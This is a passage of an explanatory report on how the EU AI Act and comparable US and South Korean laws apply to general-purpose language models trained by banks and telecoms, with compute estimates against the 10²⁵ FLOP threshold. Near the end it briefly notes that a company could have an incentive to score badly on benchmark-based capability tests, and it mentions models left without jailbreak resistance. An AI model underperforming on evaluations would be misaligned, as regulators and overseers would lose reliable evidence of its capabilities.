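To qualify, a company must publish the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the model without paying, although the licence may include proportionate safety restrictions. A.X K2's Apache 2.0 licence and the larger GigaChat 4's MIT licence appear to meet this condition. The smaller GigaChat 4 probably does not, because its special licence is free only for individuals. China Telecom's 12-billion-parameter TeleChat also looks ineligible, because commercial users have to apply for permission.

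The provider must also publish the model's architecture and information on how to use it, including its capabilities and limitations. A version of TeleChat2-3B came with a 31-byte model card, which is too short to hold all of this, so China Telecom would need to provide the information elsewhere.

The exemption removes a duty to record safety testing for open models, which developers cannot recall. The Commission reasons that these models are already transparent. Anyone can test the weights, but the weights do not show which tests the developer ran or what it decided not to fix.

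### Safety duties above 10²⁵ operations

The exemption ends when a model has what the Act calls "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or FLOP, the unit of training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four further duties for the provider:

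- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack.

At this level, the provider is legally required to red-team the model. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice may be due before training starts.

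A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. A telecom whose model crossed the threshold in 2027 but was far behind the leading models would have a reasonable case. It could not argue that its filters make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk category.

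The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Staying below the threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that a company with a very efficient model or a very large number of business users will avoid designation.

### How much compute the models used

For a language model, a standard estimate is:

training compute = 6 × parameters active per token × training tokens

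Each active parameter takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

The word "active" matters for models such as A.X K2, which use only some of their parameters for each token. K2 uses about 33 billion of its 688 billion. The Commission's version of the formula uses the total number, but it is meant for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Applying it to K2 by mistake would give 3.4 × 10²⁵, which is well over the threshold and about 20 times the correct figure.

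| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAGMA, one pass over the data | 1 billion | 207 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.01% |
| PRAGMA, from chip time | – | – | 1.5 × 10²² | 0.15% |
| Mi:dm 2.0 Base, KT's own figure | – | – | 1.7 × 10²³ | 1.7% |
| BloombergGPT | 50 billion | 708 billion | 2 × 10²³ | 2% |
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 16% |
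| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
| TeleChat2 115B | 115 billion | 10 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 69% |

The BloombergGPT row is calculated for one pass over all the text Bloomberg collected. Bloomberg reports 2.4 × 10²³ and the Apertus team reports 6.74 × 10²⁴, so the formula's estimates are close to both reported figures.

PRAGMA has two rows because Revolut's published figures allow two methods. The chip-time method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Revolut used 32 chips for about two weeks. If each had a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the Commission's figure for Nvidia's H100, and achieved 40 per cent of it, the total is:

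32 × 1,209,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 1.5 × 10²²

That is about 12 times the one-pass estimate. PRAGMA's training may have gone through the data many times, or the chips may have achieved much less than 40 per cent. Either way, the model is far below both EU thresholds.

Sberbank's GigaChat 4 uses about 41 billion parameters per token. Its training would have reached 10²⁵ floating-point operations only if Sberbank had trained it on about 41 trillion tokens, five times as many as A.X K2 was trained on.

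The table mostly covers pretraining compute, but the legal total also includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating unpublished synthetic data. For instance, SK Telecom used a teacher model to write some of K2's training examples, so that compute counts. Compute used for red-teaming and other evaluations doesn't count, which is sensible, because otherwise a company could push its model over the threshold by testing it more.

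Apertus is the model most worth watching because it is close to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Version 1.5 trained the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission counts further training by the same provider toward the same model, so the total is now about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, starting from the team's own figure. Roughly 6 trillion more tokens would take it over the threshold. The Swiss developers, who have chosen not to make the model resistant to jailbreaks, would then lose the open-source exemption and have to do adversarial testing.

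### When internal use counts as placing a model on the market

A company that keeps its model in-house may still have to comply with the EU AI Act. The Commission considers a general-purpose model to be on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Other internal use is exempt unless the model has systemic risk, according to the Act's recital 97, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

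The following results assume that the model is general-purpose and that the company operates in the EU:

| Use | On the market? |
|---|---|
| Research, with no use in products | No |
| Helping staff search internal manuals | Probably not |
| Helping engineers keep a phone network running | Probably, if the work depends on it |
| Helping staff decide loan applications | Yes, because it affects applicants' rights |
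| Answering customers' questions | Yes |

BloombergGPT belongs in the top row because Bloomberg describes it as a research model that none of its products use. The smaller language models that Bloomberg builds for the Terminal would be on the market if they are general enough to count as general-purpose models.

This broader reading has a weakness. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market", and a bank that runs its own model has not obviously supplied it to anyone. The reading comes from a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and from the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that has studied the question, also sees some uncertainty. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, a bank should follow the Commission's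 reading, because the Commission decides whom to investigate.

### Whether a transaction model is general-purpose

A transaction model like PRAGMA is very unlikely to count as a general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. PRAGMA used far less compute and generates none of these. Visa's TransactionGPT can generate payments, but a payment record is not language in the Commission's sense.

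A model above the guide figure can fall outside the definition if it does only a narrow set of tasks, and one below it can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The Commission's examples of narrow tasks include transcribing speech, playing chess and modelling the weather, but none concerns bank records.

The best argument for including PRAGMA is Recital 98 of the Act, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, "should be considered to display significant generality". The largest PRAGMA has a billion parameters and learned by self-supervision, filling in hidden parts of 24 billion events. Revolut also uses it for six main tasks and promotes it as a replacement for several separate models.

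The argument is probably wrong, because all six tasks are predictions about a bank's customers, while a general-purpose model has to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. PRAGMA cannot translate a letter or write code. The Commission also considered recital 98 when it chose its guide figure, and decided that language gives a model its breadth.

BloombergGPT took more than 10²³ floating-point operations to train and generates text on any subject, so it would count as general-purpose despite its training on financial data. Mi:dm 2.0, A.X K2, Apertus and TeleChat2 115B would too.

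Revolut is still subject to the Act despite falling outside the definition, because credit scoring is a high-risk use with its own duties, whatever model produces the score.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act states the duties in general terms, and a voluntary code explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code, which has three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chapters on transparency and copyright are for any provider of a general-purpose model, and the chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk.

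Signing makes compliance easier to show. The Commission will mainly check whether a signatory keeps its commitments, and may reduce a fine because of those commitments. Providers that don't sign have to explain how their own methods meet the law, and can expect more requests for information and access.

By September 2026 the signatories included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral AI, while xAI had signed only the safety chapter. None of the seven organisations studied here had signed. The signatory most like them is Fastweb, an Italian telecom company that has trained its own Italian-language model.

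Their absence is weak evidence about their safety work, because some may offer no general-purpose model in the EU, and providers can comply without signing. A telecom that trained its model with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations can still adopt the safety commitments voluntarily, and doing so would show customers which tests it had agreed to run.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mi:dm 2.0, which KT launched in July 2025, would get the extra time if KT had made it available in the EU before August. Apertus does not get it because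 it was released in September 2025.

The size of the fines matters more to in-house developers than to start-ups. A telecom with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million over a model that earned it almost nothing.

The AI Office has started enforcement by asking companies for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also offers separate channels for complaints from the public, for companies that build on a model, and for whistleblowers (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Someone harmed by a telecom's chatbot might therefore be able to complain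 to the Commission even if the telecom offered no channel of its own.

The AI Office may struggle to examine many models closely. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Frontier labs are reporting serious incidents, so a bank's mid-sized language model is unlikely to be among the first the office examines.

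In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed many of the rules for high-risk uses. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027. The amendment did not roll back any rules already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* on the information site euaiact.com.

The EU's AI Office now has sole oversight of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A telecom with its own model and its own customer chatbot would deal with one supervisor for both. National authorities still oversee certain exceptions, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains, so a bank should check which supervisor it has before it launches a system.

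### Higher thresholds in the United States and South Korea

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act all set their compute threshold for safety duties at ten times the EU's.

| Law | Compute | Other conditions | Main safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | The Commission can also designate models | Evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
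| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | More duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Main duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ | The model must also be highly advanced and pose serious risks | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life; monitor incidents; report to the ministry |

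California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, and the amended act takes effect in January 2027. New York's new oversight office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises many banks.

The revenue test is meant to protect start-ups, but it does little for large banks and telecoms, whose main business brings in far more than $500 million. Whether the law covers them therefore depends on how much compute they use for training. TeleChat2 115B, the largest model in the estimates above, would have needed about 14 times as much compute to reach the 10²⁶ threshold.

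South Korea's AI law has applied since January 2026. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 with about a sixtieth of the compute that would trigger the law's safety duties, so the law did not require the company to test the model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Regardless of compute, companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and must meet separate duties for "high-impact" uses such as loan screening. The maximum fine is 30 million won, which is trivial for a company the size of SK Telecom, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

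China's pre-release review has no compute threshold, so it can cover a public chatbot that all four of these laws would leave alone.

### Rules for governments' own use in the EU

The AI Act applies to public bodies as well as companies. A ministry that trained a general-purpose model and supplied it on the EU market could count as a provider, with the same duties and compute threshold as a telecom.

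A public body that wants to use AI for a high-risk purpose, such as assessing visa applications or eligibility for benefits, must first assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. The assessment describes how the body will use the system, who could be harmed and how, how people will oversee it, and what the body will do if something goes wrong. Banks that use AI for credit scoring have to do the same.

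The duty starts on 2 December 2027. The Commission has published a draft template and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk. Public bodies will have to update the assessment when important facts change and notify a national authority of the results.

Basing the assessment on how a model is used suits a model like Apertus well. A translation tool for tourist leaflets and a tool that helps decide asylum claims could run on the same weights, but only the asylum tool can cause someone to lose the right to stay. A model's small size does not exempt it from the assessment. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where a mistake could be at least as serious.

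### The case for and against compute thresholds

A compute threshold is easy to apply. A company can calculate whether its model will cross the threshold before training, when it can still plan the tests it will need. It does not have to agree with the regulator on what counts as a dangerous ability. The Commission also notes that compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, although it calls that number an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

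A threshold also exempts small developers. A university group that trains a modest model should not need a biosecurity team. On Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours, roughly 650 times what Revolut used for its largest PRAGMA model. At $2 per chip-hour, though, the run would cost about $14 million, which a major bank could easily afford.

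#### Efficiency

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed compute threshold can come to exclude models as capable as those it was written to cover. If the compute needed halved every year, then after three years a company could match a model that had needed 10²⁵ operations with 1.25 × 10²⁴, which is less than SK Telecom used for A.X K2.

Training compute is already a poor guide to which of these models most needs a safety test. Apertus 70B used about four times as much as K2, but K2 needs testing more because it has strong science scores and no published dangerous-capability evaluation. Training compute also doesn't show how people run a model, such as whether they turn on K2's reasoning mode, which is more vulnerable.

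The Commission can change the EU threshold and add other indicators, such as benchmark results. Lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient would cover more developers, including some whose models are harmless. Benchmarks would be a more direct measure of a model's capabilities, but a company only gets the results after it has trained the model, and it could have an incentive to score badly.

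#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a telecom uses a teacher that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and has 100 billion active parameters. The teacher generates a trillion tokens of unpublished text, which takes about 2 × 10²³ operations. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on 5 trillion tokens, including that text, takes another 9 × 10²³. The student's official total is 1.1 × 10²⁴, about a ninth of the threshold, though it has learned some of the abilities of a teacher trained with five times the threshold.

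Counting all of the teacher model's training compute toward a distilled model's total would create a different problem, because almost every small model trained on a frontier model's answers would then exceed the threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took a compromise approach, covering a distilled model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. A capability test would be fairer, since some distilled models learn much more from their teachers than others.

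#### Narrow models

A model trained with little compute can still do harm. PRAGMA used at most about 0.15 per cent of the EU compute threshold, on the estimates above, but a single fault in the model could lead to wrong decisions about many customers.

This is a good reason not to rely on compute alone, but a weak argument against having a threshold. Compute thresholds mainly target severe, widespread dangers from very capable models, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. Rules on credit scoring address unfair refusals by models of any size. A regulator needs both kinds of rule, but the EU has delayed its high-risk rules, which cover credit scoring, until December 2027.

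#### Checking the numbers

Companies estimate their own compute, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent. For Apertus 1.5, an underestimate of that size would give a reported total of about 9.9 × 10²⁴, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. According to Uuk, civil society organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their compute.

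Outsiders can do this for Apertus because its developers published the parameter count, the token count and their own total, but not for a company that keeps its token count private. Publishing that count would let anyone check whether a model is above the threshold, and would reveal little about how the model works.
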